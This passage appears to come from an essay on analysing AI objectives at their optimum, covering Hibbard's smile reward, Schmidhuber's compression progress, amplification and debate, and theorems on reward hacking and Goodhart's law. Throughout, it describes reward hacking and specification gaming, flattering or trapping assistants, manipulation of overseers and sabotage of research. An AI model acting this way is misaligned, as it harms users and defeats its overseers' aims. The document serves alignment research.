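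Hibbard can fairly reply that the counting argument is about limited data, while limit analysis assumes the data is unlimited. If the training set included correctly labelled molecular smileys, an ideal recogniser would reject them. The smiley case, the most famous example of limit analysis, therefore mostly illustrates estimation error.

But *Magical Categories* also considers a recogniser that accepts exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. A weak AI could earn reward from it only by pleasing people. A sufficiently powerful one would earn more by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles and making copies. More labelling would not help, because the recogniser already works perfectly. This is specification error, so Hibbard's complaint about a stupid recogniser does not apply.

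#### The revisions

Hibbard had already changed his design in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep relearning what human happiness looks like and be rewarded when people agreed with it. Another would learn behaviour that produced happiness as the first set defined it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He thought the new optimum would be a horde of easily made objects that count as programmers, all agreeing that hydrogen atoms are happy.

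Hibbard then withdrew the hard-wiring and asked Yudkowsky for a fairer test, in which he would attack a strong design and say whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness. In Hibbard's version, the AI recognises people and their emotions as well as any human does and keeps relearning as people change. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so it gains nothing by killing miserable people. It averages happiness, so it gains nothing by simply adding people, and it gives unhappiness extra weight. It also models what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another.

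None of these conditions stops the AI from altering people so that they are easier to please. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that his 2001 proposal might lead an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. He then finds the same flaw in a more careful objective, under which the AI asks a simulated version of each person to rate their future life from 0 to 1 and maximises the average rating.

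His repair has the person's present self, rather than their future self, rate the future life. In an example with invented numbers, helping someone leads to a life that both selves rate 0.8, while brain surgery leads to a life that the altered self rates 1 and the present self rates 0.05. Surgery therefore scores higher than helping under the flawed objective but lower under the repaired one.

Hibbard closes other gaps in the same way. He counts only people alive when the ratings are taken, because the AI might otherwise create new people who are easy to satisfy. Those who die score 0 from then on, because dropping them from the average would reward killing anyone with a low rating. He also wants the AI to relearn people's values periodically, since people today would not want to live under the prejudices of past centuries.

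Hibbard's revised objective can still be exploited in one way. The simulated present-day person rates the future after a guided look at a short stretch of it, so the top score goes to whichever future makes the best impression on a visitor. Hibbard doesn't present the design as a final answer. Still, he applied limit analysis to his own objective and got a better one, which is how its advocates hope the method will work.

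### Schmidhuber's compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, wanted to explain curiosity. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives an agent a program that compresses everything it has ever observed, and rewards the agent whenever the program learns to do so in fewer bits. If h is the history so far, p₁ the old compressor, p₂ the improved one and C the cost in bits, then

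reward = C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h)

Discovering Newton's law of gravity earns a large reward because one short formula replaces long records of falling apples. Schmidhuber argues that art, music and jokes are rewarding in the same way, by revealing patterns the observer had not yet noticed.

The compression progress objective was partly a repair of Schmidhuber's 1990 version, which rewarded prediction error. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe how an agent with the earlier reward gets stuck in front of a television showing static, which it can never predict and never learns from. An agent rewarded for compression progress gains nothing from watching static or from staying in a dark room, where there is nothing left to learn.

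After Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky raised a counterexample in which the agent builds a device that encrypts a long row of 1s and then reveals the key. If the row is a million bits long and the key is 128 bits, the stream looks random before the key arrives and takes about a million bits to store. Afterwards, the agent can store it as the key and a short program. The agent has saved nearly a million bits without learning anything about the world, and it can do the same again a moment later.

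*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits Steve Rayhawk with an almost identical objection and adds a point about computing time that matters for limit analysis in general. Suppose the agent can use unlimited computing time without penalty. It can then store the first stretch of the stream and a program that tries every possible key against it. The agent can find the key by itself this way, so revealing the key saves no bits and earns no reward. A real agent couldn't rely on this search, because there are about 3 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys, and trying a trillion a second could take 10^19 years.

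So the flaw disappears when the compressor has unlimited computing power. But Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited power, and it misleads them. An analyst who makes everything unlimited would wrongly pass the objective. She has to keep the compressor's computing power limited and imagine unlimited skill only in choosing actions, much as Garrabrant's suggester and checker need separate treatment.

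Looks proposes weighting the data by importance, so that the system is rewarded for compressing faces or the contents of books but not random-looking strings. That would block the trick, but somebody then has to write down what is important, which is most of the original problem.

It is less clear whether Schmidhuber ever proposed the objective that Yudkowsky refuted. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, says that Schmidhuber's talk proposed compression gain as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. The New Atlantis (2009), in a report written during the talk, describes a theory of human curiosity, art and humour and mentions no such proposal. The 2008 paper says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and that curiosity helps when rewards are rare. It also openly ignores the possibility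 that curiosity might be harmful. Compression progress fails badly as the complete goal of a powerful AI, but it may be fine as a small bonus for a robot that can't build encryption devices. Herrmann and Schmidhuber still defend it as a guide to what a system should learn next.

### The options a designer considers

Arbital describes both failures with one schema. Let U be the objective and V the intended goal.

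1. The designer considers some set of policies, N, and finds that policy π₁ has the highest expected U.
2. She also expects π₁ to be good by the standard of V, so she concludes that maximising U is a good idea.
3. The system searches a different set, M. It contains π₁, but it also contains π₀, which she never considered and which has a higher expected U.
4. If π₀ is much worse than π₁ by the standard of V, the objective has an unforeseen maximum.

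For Schmidhuber, π₁ was doing science and art, and π₀ was the encryption device. His reasoning about π₁ was correct, since science does produce compression progress, and more of it than anything else he had thought of.

Arbital suggests that such omissions occur because people asked how to produce smiles search for ways that they would like, so they never think of tiny plastic faces. A test run can also miss such possibilities, because during development the system may only be able to reach a smaller set of policies that leaves out π₀. Its good behaviour is then little evidence of what it will do with more options.

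#### Why the optimum is often extreme

Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* gives a reason to expect π₀ to be strange as well as unforeseen. He credits Russell with observing that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features the objective omits to extreme values. In the smiles example, the number of smiles that a fixed amount of matter can make equals its total mass divided by the mass of each smile. The objective rewards the number and ignores the size, so the best size is the smallest that still counts as a smile. The matter in one 70-kilogram person would make 70 billion smiles weighing a microgram each.

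The odd result is systematic, because each reduction in size raises the score, whereas a vague instruction might produce an odd result by chance. If the objective had also rewarded size, the optimum would have moved to an extreme of whatever property the objective still left out.

### Patching

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding the bad option may not help much. If behaviour X scores highest and the designers add a penalty for X, the new highest scorer may be the behaviour most like X that escapes the penalty, because behaviours close to X usually share whatever made X score well.

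*AI Alignment*, a talk by Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI that is rewarded for smiles and considers injecting people with heroin. The programmers therefore penalise giving people drugs. A more capable version instead plans to make people's brains produce very high levels of their own opiates. The encrypted stream gets around Schmidhuber's exclusion of television static in roughly the same way.

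Yudkowsky's other example is a magic broom told to fill a cauldron. If more water always scores higher, the broom floods the workshop. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helpers that carry the rest. If they give it a score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, it keeps pouring because that raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. If they tell it to accept any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of filling the cauldron, flooding the workshop is still an acceptable plan. The broom might choose that plan if another part of the system, such as one that saves disk space, happens to favour it.

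The news feed with the provocation dial shows when a patch works. Suppose the company bans settings above 9. The optimum moves to 9, where people watch for 66 minutes and user benefit is −3.5, up from −10. A limit protects users only if it is much lower, as the editors' limit of 4 was. Patching is easy here because there is only one dial and the company can see all of it. An AI that acts in the world has many variables it can change, and its designer can cap only the ones she thinks of.

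Yudkowsky calls it a hypothesis that most patches won't fix the problem. At least one old case supports it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes how a program called Eurisko found winning strategies for a naval wargame, then found others nearby after rule changes meant to stop the first ones. The same post discusses whether an AI could infer the remaining patches from a few examples, so that nobody has to list every prohibition. It includes the concern that the AI might learn to manipulate whoever supplies the patches. Another response is to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, which gives up useful options along with harmful ones.

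### Imitation, approval and debate

Hibbard and Schmidhuber each picked something in the world to maximise. Later proposals put human judgement into the objective instead, and their optimum is often hard to work out.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes imitative amplification. A person answers questions with help from a model M, and the developers train M to imitate the answers that the person and M produce together. The improved M helps the person give better answers, and the training repeats. With infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, M becomes an enormous tree of people, each consulting others.

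Hubinger thinks this objective has a strong claim to be outer aligned at optimum because he can say what its optimum is: a tree containing only people, whom the designers choose and instruct. If the developers instead train M to maximise the approval of the person consulting it, the limit is a tree of people interspersed with models that give whatever answers their judges most approve of. That tree isn't safe if bad answers can easily win people over, which Hubinger thinks is extremely likely. The judge could write her own answer first and approve of M's only if it is similar, but seeing M's answer might still change her mind.

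In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Each model can win by exposing the other's tricks, so false answers should lose. Hubinger doubts that they always do, because a false claim can be more persuasive and offer fewer points to attack. His main complaint is that nobody knows what perfect play looks like. This is a weaker verdict than the one on smiles, because Hubinger says only that he can't rule out a bad behaviour with a higher score, whereas Hibbard's critics named one.

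Critics questioned whether the tree of people should pass the test. Human societies do things that no sensible individual would choose, so a tree of well-meaning people could go wrong as a whole. The tree might also receive an input, such as a misleading argument or blackmail, that corrupts whoever reads it and then spreads. A hypothetical tree in which each person consults three others, ten levels deep, contains 88,573 people. If the input corrupts one reader in a thousand, we should expect it to corrupt about 89 of them.

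Another critic pointed out that the tree is trivially safe if its members refuse to answer anything except simple arithmetic, so calling it aligned is uninformative unless we also specify how capable it is. Hubinger largely accepted this, and thinks a carefully instructed tree is more likely to be too weak to compete than to be misaligned. But some hard problems may require searching for the answer people would most approve of, and a tree that runs such a search has the old problem again. Knowing the optimum makes imitation easier to analyse, but this advantage shrinks as the people in the tree take on harder work.

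### Designs meant to get safer with optimisation

Two proposals from 2025 try to reverse the usual pattern, so that pushing harder on the objective makes the system safer.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system with no goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. If the evidence favours one theory over another by 70 to 30, the best-scoring answer reflects both in that proportion. More computing power should bring the answers closer to these ideal probabilities, so an overconfident answer indicates too little optimisation. They also suggest using the system as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

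The argument depends on several assumptions. The initial weights on theories must be sensible, or the "malign" programs of the universal prior could return. Training must come close to the optimum on the questions that matter, including rare ones about catastrophe. It must also not reward the system for influencing events, because otherwise the forecaster that causes a bank run would score as well as the one that keeps the bank open. The guardrail also needs its own analysis, because an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept is optimising against the guardrail's mistakes, even if the guardrail has no goals.

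The other design is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The AI is trained through debate, and the argument rests on four claims: the AI has become good at debate; being good at debate means that it is mostly honest; it won't become much less honest in use, because training continues; and the setting it works in can tolerate some errors.

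Only the second of these claims is about the optimum, and Hubinger doubted it. Debate researchers had found a specific reason for doubt. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many steps that everyone suspects a mistake but nobody can find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which an honest player can win without doing vastly more computation than the opponent. It works if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the individual steps, and critics can dispute that specific condition. The other three claims concern training and use, so the safety case would be incomplete even if the optimum were perfect.

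### Two objectives for a consumer assistant

In his book, Hibbard imagines a company that gives everyone an electronic companion to talk to. The company's central AI learns how people influence one another, in more detail than any human could follow, and the chief executive gives up and tells it to maximise profits. Hibbard expects the AI to treat the law as a cost and to do harm wherever it can avoid the penalty.

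Few people will be surprised that profit is a poor objective for a companion, so this invented example compares it with a kinder one. An assistant helps self-employed people with their taxes for $20 a month. The intended goal is to get users' taxes right and make their lives easier. The company could train the assistant to maximise subscription revenue or the average rating users give after each conversation.

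| What the assistant does | Months subscribed | Revenue per user | Average rating out of 5 | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches users to do their own accounts | 3 | $60 | 4.2 | Correct taxes, no further fees |
| Does the accounts well, explains nothing | 36 | $720 | 4.4 | Correct taxes, some dependence |
| Praises users and approves doubtful deductions | 10 | $200 | 4.9 | A tax penalty |
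| Stores records so that no other program can read them | 60 | $1,200 | 2.1 | Poor service, no easy way out |
| Acts as a confidant and warns users off accountants | 48 | $960 | 4.8 | Dependence and bad advice |

An assistant perfectly optimised for revenue would trap its users, and one perfectly optimised for user ratings would flatter them. OpenAI already withdrew a version of ChatGPT in 2025 for being too flattering.

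Users notice the harm from maximising revenue sooner than the harm from maximising the average rating. A trapped user knows that she is unhappy, sees the fee on her bank statement and gives a rating of 2.1. A flattered user reports that all is well until the tax office writes to her, and the company's figures show no problem either. Revenue also gives the company some stake in what happens to a user later, because a bankrupt customer stops paying. The average rating sounds more humane but is worse in this respect, because it gives the company no stake in what happens to a user after she has given five stars.

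A manager might combine them and maximise revenue subject to an average rating of at least 4, which rules out the trap. If she considered only the first four rows, she would expect the second, a decent service. But she did not foresee the actual maximum, in which the assistant becomes a confidant. This earns more than the decent service and keeps people from leaving almost as well as the trap did.

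She could avoid part of the problem by limiting what the assistant can do. If users can export their records at any time, the assistant can't trap them, so predicting the trap would be a false alarm. It is much harder to stop an assistant that talks to people from flattering them.

### How much these cases prove

Nobody has built Hibbard's or Schmidhuber's system as a powerful AI, so the critics' predictions have never been tested. Their arguments show only that certain bad behaviours would score higher than the intended ones if the system were able to carry them out.

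The cases are also a biased sample. People write essays about objectives that fail in memorable ways, not about those that pass, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often the test finds a flaw. Some flaws also took ingenuity to find. Most people who heard Schmidhuber would probably not have thought of encryption, and a team that finds no flaw may have lacked someone like Yudkowsky or Rayhawk. Failing the test is therefore much stronger evidence that an objective is flawed than passing is that it is sound.

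Collections of exploits from real experiments help answer one part of the question, whether designers overlook high-scoring options. In 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One researcher wanted creatures that jump, so he scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Even in a simulated world made of a few blocks, this change led to a similar exploit, a creature with a heavy head on a long pole that toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

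DeepMind's list of what it calls specification gaming had about 60 examples by 2020. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead.

These systems had nothing like superhuman intelligence, and their designers had far fewer options to consider than Hibbard did. That makes it hard to believe anyone could reliably list a powerful AI's options. But the collections were also selected for surprise, and they don't count the experiments in which a simple score worked. Most of the researchers noticed the exploit by watching the creature and could then easily change the score. Some exploits used errors in the simulator's physics, which an analyst could not have found by studying the objective alone.

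A more informative test would be to give critics a set of objectives before anyone trains on them, have them write down what they expect to score highest on each, and compare their predictions with what the trained systems do. The critics would have to make predictions for every objective, including the ones they think are fine.

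## Theorems: when the optimum of a proxy goes wrong

A theorem covers every objective that meets its assumptions, so it avoids the bias of hand-picked cases. But its conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions, and some of them are stronger than they look.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a very small example of the problem. A system can produce three outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60 per cent of its weight to acceptability and 40 per cent to an irrelevant quality, on which the outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the optimum is the least acceptable output, even though reward and acceptability are positively correlated if that output is rare. With 70 per cent of the weight on acceptability, the reward would still be imperfect, but the outputs would score 0.69, 0.51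 and 0.58, and the optimum would be the most acceptable output.

### Leaving things out when resources are limited

The best-known theorem is about objectives that omit something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Raising any feature uses up limited resources, and each feature has a minimum value. The person builds a robot whose objective increases with some of the features and ignores the others.

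If the robot settles in some final state, every feature omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only the first two. To add some numbers, suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0, so utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement quality, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement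 quality are at 7.07 each and the other two are at 0.

This optimum is worse than the starting point, but only by about 12 per cent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions for optimisation to do unlimited damage. Roughly, the first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In simple cases, diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition if the benefit from each extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero. The second is that some feature omitted from the proxy has a low enough minimum value.

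A smaller invented example shows how much the floor matters. Let utility be (1 − e^−x) + (1 − e^−y), let x + y be at most 0, and let the objective be x alone. Both x and y start at 0, where utility is 0. If y can fall only to −1, maximising x brings utility to about −1.1. If y can fall to −3, utility drops to about −18, and if y can fall to −10, utility drops to about −22,000. The objective is the same each time, so an analyst can't judge the damage without knowing how far the neglected feature can fall.

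A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post about a different model of the problem, calls the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading. In his view, the resource assumption rules out changes that improve several things at once, which are common in reality. This objection loses some force in the limit, because a perfect optimiser will already have made every improvement that requires no trade-off. But the assumption also implies that lowering an omitted feature always frees something useful, which is often false even at the optimum. A factory that maximises output will not starve its workers if it needs them strong, even though its objective doesn't include their health. So the analyst should ask whether each omitted feature competes with the objective or helps to produce it, and whether that will change, since the factory may later replace its workers with machines.

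An objective that names every feature can still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that cares about the same features that people care about, and finds conditions under which the state it values most can be the one people value least.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two approaches can avoid this failure. If the robot can hold every omitted feature constant, improving a suitable objective makes the person better off. Alternatively, the person can keep rewriting the objective to include the features that matter most to her at the margin. A robot that wastes nothing is then guaranteed to improve her situation as long as the world has changed only a little, after which she must choose the features again. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to react and does not interfere with her updates.

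### Comparing every pair of policies

The next theorem needs no assumption about resources. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some policy A scores higher on the proxy than another policy B, but B is better under the true reward. The paper proves that if a system can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant.

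Their cleaning robot example shows why. Cleaning the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 point for each room. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, more than any single room, so a higher proxy score never means a worse result.

If the robot can choose at random, it could clean all three rooms with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise do nothing. This policy averages 1.2 points on the proxy and 1.8 in true value. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 point but is worth 2, so the random policy scores higher on the proxy despite having lower true value. We can build a pair like this whenever some policy stands at a different fraction of the way from worst to best on the two scales. Cleaning only the kitchen, for example, is 33 per cent of the way up the proxy's scale and 44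 per cent of the way up the true one. The only way to prevent such pairs is to make the fractions equal for every policy, and then the proxy is just the true reward in different units.

The full proof covers policies that randomise separately at each step, and it assumes a finite number of states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains all the small variations on at least one policy. The result does not extend to finite sets of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues show that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the condition for finite sets, requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on a line.

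#### Why this is not a theorem about the optimum

Skalse and colleagues compare all pairs of policies, whereas limit analysis involves only the policy that scores highest. The cleaning robot's proxy is hackable but passes limit analysis, because its highest-scoring policy is to clean the whole house, which is what the owner wants.

This is not unusual. Skalse and colleagues note that, in principle, for any desired behaviour there is a reward function that makes it optimal. A designer who knows exactly what she wants done can give 1 point for each correct action and 0 for anything else. The policy that maximises this reward does what she wants, though the reward may rank two mediocre policies wrongly.

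The two standards are still connected through the options the system has. Suppose the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, and a weak battery lets the robot clean either the kitchen alone or the attic and bedroom. The proxy's optimum is now the attic and bedroom, which together are worth only 2.5. A proxy is hackable if it gives the wrong optimum for at least one possible pair of options. Limit analysis tests the options the analyst expects the system to have, so a proxy that passes may still give the wrong optimum if those options later change.

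Skalse and colleagues prove that considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't fix a proxy, but their theorem puts no lower limit on the harm. In the earlier example of the house with a kitchen worth 2, the best possible value is 4.5. A robot that skips the attic 1 per cent of the time scores 2.99 on the proxy and is worth 4.49. One that skips the kitchen 0.9 per cent of the time scores 2.991 and is worth 4.482. The proxy ranks the second robot higher, although it is worth 0.008 less.

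Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. One reason is that it counts excellent policies with low proxy scores as evidence against the proxy. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank that achievement badly. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability, but it doesn't follow that optimising these rewards is unsafe, because the optimum of a hackable proxy can still be good.

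### Errors with light and heavy tails

Another group of theorems treats the proxy as the goal plus an error and asks what happens as selection gets stricter. Write U = V + E, where U is the proxy, V the goal and E the error. Suppose, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, that V and E are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same variance, s². The average value of V among options that score exactly u is

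u × Cov(U, V) / Var(U) = u × s² / 2s² = u/2

The covariance is s² because E is independent of V, and the variance of U is 2s² because the variances of independent variables add. V is therefore half a point higher on average for each extra point on the proxy, however high the score. If V has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 options has an average V of about 1.8, and the best-scoring of a million has about 3.4. A noisier proxy gives smaller gains, but even if the error has nine times the variance of the goal, V still rises by an average of a tenth of a point for each point on the proxy.

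These gains depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. On a bell curve they do so very quickly. If both parts follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the most likely way to reach a total of 10 is to get 5 from each, which is about 70 billion times as likely as getting 10 from the error and 0 from the goal. A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rare more slowly than on any exponential curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses a curve proportional to e^−√|x|, for which one extreme part is more likely than two moderate ones. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, a very high score almost always means a very large error.

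*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves one result where strong selection on the proxy U fails to raise the goal V, and one where it succeeds. Suppose V and the error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, then as the threshold for U rises, the average V of the options that pass returns to the average of all options. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the options that pass grows without limit.

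The invented example below compares two judges. One judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The other is exactly right 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise adds 100 points by mistake. In both cases, V follows a standard bell curve.

| Minimum score to pass | Average V, bell-curve errors | Average V, rare large mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 |
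| 3 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.001 |

Up to a threshold of 3, the second judge is better. At 4 she is nearly useless, because true values that high are much rarer than her mistakes. If we had tested the two judges only at modest thresholds, we would have chosen the wrong one. Her errors are not strictly heavy-tailed, since they never exceed 100, and a threshold above 100 would begin to select for V again. With a true heavy tail, larger mistakes would always be possible.

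El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how strongly goal and proxy remain correlated among the top scorers. With bell curves, the correlation fades extremely slowly. Their formula implies that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 should remain useful until we select roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among top scorers turns negative. They suggest that it may then be counterproductive to select fewer than the top 14 per cent with an overall correlation of 0.99, or the top 49 per cent with 0.9. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These are rules of thumb, but they show that how far we can safely select depends heavily on the distributions as well as the overall correlation.

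*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises these results by comparing tails. Selection keeps helping if the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. "Harmful" here means worse than milder selection. If the goal and the error are independent, selecting by a threshold cannot make average V lower than it would be with no selection, because a higher V never lowers an option's chance of passing. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* therefore complained that "catastrophic" is a strange word for getting back to where we started. That seems right for a weak system that does little by default, but less so for a powerful one whose default behaviour is already dangerous.

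#### Why staying close to a safe model may not help

Developers often train language models against a reward model and add a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. They usually measure this difference by KL divergence, which compares how likely the new and original models are to give each answer. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the original model are heavy-tailed, a new model can get an average reward as high as you like with almost no penalty.

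The policy raises its average score by very occasionally giving an enormously overrated answer. One answer in a million that scores 10 million raises the average by 10. The other 999,999 answers can stay the same, so the average quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, so this failure may not be common at present. Experiments have found over-optimisation anyway, and they suspect this is because the assumption of independence does not hold.

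### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a poor assumption for many of the failures people worry about. In Hibbard's case, the molecular smileys score highly because they are unlike the happy people he wanted, so the error is largest where the goal is least satisfied.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For bell curves it turns out not to matter much. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. When the proxy must exceed a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

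m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and c = 0, this gives m/2, as in the earlier calculation. The goal keeps rising whenever a + c is positive, which only requires that the proxy and the goal be positively correlated to begin with. Majka and El-Mhamdi guarantee this by assuming that the goal varies more than the error does.

In the second model, errors have heavy tails, and large errors are more likely when the goal is small. The goal averages 1, but selecting for the proxy now drives it towards its minimum of zero. For one setting of the model, options that score above 100 on the proxy have an average goal of about 0.0001. Surprisingly, a somewhat lighter tail makes this worse. Two settings further on, the average is about 0.00000001, because large errors are rarer and it takes an even smaller goal to produce one.

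This result comes closest to the fears behind limit analysis, since selection ends up far worse than doing nothing. But it involves one kind of dependence, and other kinds have milder effects. It is mainly useful to analysts as a reason to look for bad options that are also easy to overrate.

Ordinary accuracy checks may not find them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so the proxy looks equally reliable everywhere. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is thickest where the goal's value is lowest. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the average value of the goal falls without limit.

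More accurate measurement can make selection worse. Kwa and colleagues describe a goal, V, that follows a standard bell curve and is measured with an error whose standard deviation is 2. If V and the error are independent, selecting for higher scores improves V indefinitely. But if very good and very bad options are measured perfectly, so that errors remain only where V lies between −1 and 1, high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, and V stops improving. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average of V as 0, but it should be 1, because the mediocre options that reach a very high score are mostly those with V near 1. A team that spent its whole budget on measuring the best candidates more precisely could therefore choose worse ones.

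### How much information a safe proxy needs

The theorems so far take a proxy as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a system about her preferences before it could optimise them safely. In their model, a proxy gives each outcome a reward, regardless of how the system brought it about. The system knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which makes it the perfect optimiser of limit analysis.

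They define catastrophe by comparing two systems. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but fairly safe. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. The second is a superintelligent robot that perfectly pursues an arbitrary reward, and it may rearrange the world into something nobody could live in. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between these two.

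Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum number of bits that a safe proxy must carry about the designer's true preferences:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the safety threshold. The baseline term, q, is the average true reward from perfectly optimising the best unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable system could bring it about if it tried. Attainability, p, is the highest of these chances. The square bracket measures roughly how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The designer has to do this many times, because any safe outcome on her list may be impossible. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, she needs a list of about a million.

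#### Working the bound

Take p = 0.000001, v = 0.5 and q = 0.01. The square bracket is

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits. This is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, and no developer would find that prohibitive.

Marklund and colleagues reach a very different conclusion for a coding agent. They say that specifying one outcome, a full record of the agent's future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 7 bits, even if describing it in full would take terabytes.

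For the square bracket to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, which is the chance of correctly guessing 16 trillion coin tosses in a row. If q is 10^−100 and p is still one in a million, the bound is only about 21 megabytes. With p at one in a billion, it is 21 gigabytes, which is a lot of human judgement to collect but not an astronomical amount.

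The theorem gives only a minimum, so the real requirement may be much more than 290 kilobytes. But the claim that the burden is prohibitive depends on an extremely small baseline term, which Marklund and colleagues do not estimate.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A system that learned it is bad to burn down a house with a red door would have learned nothing about burning down a house with a green door. Real reward models generalise, and people rely on this.

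Marklund and colleagues address this in a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells that share the same reward. The formula is the same, but p is now the chance that at least one outcome in a given cell is attainable. They argue that p might stay small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If the outcomes in a cell are only loosely linked, the bound nearly disappears. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. A real coding agent probably lies somewhere between these extremes, but we can't work out where from either theorem.

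### Stopping short of the optimum

Theorem 3 of the same paper gives a more hopeful result for a system that maximises the proxy but is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However few bits the proxy carries, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will produce a better result than those policies, provided there is some chance that those policies differ in true value. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law.

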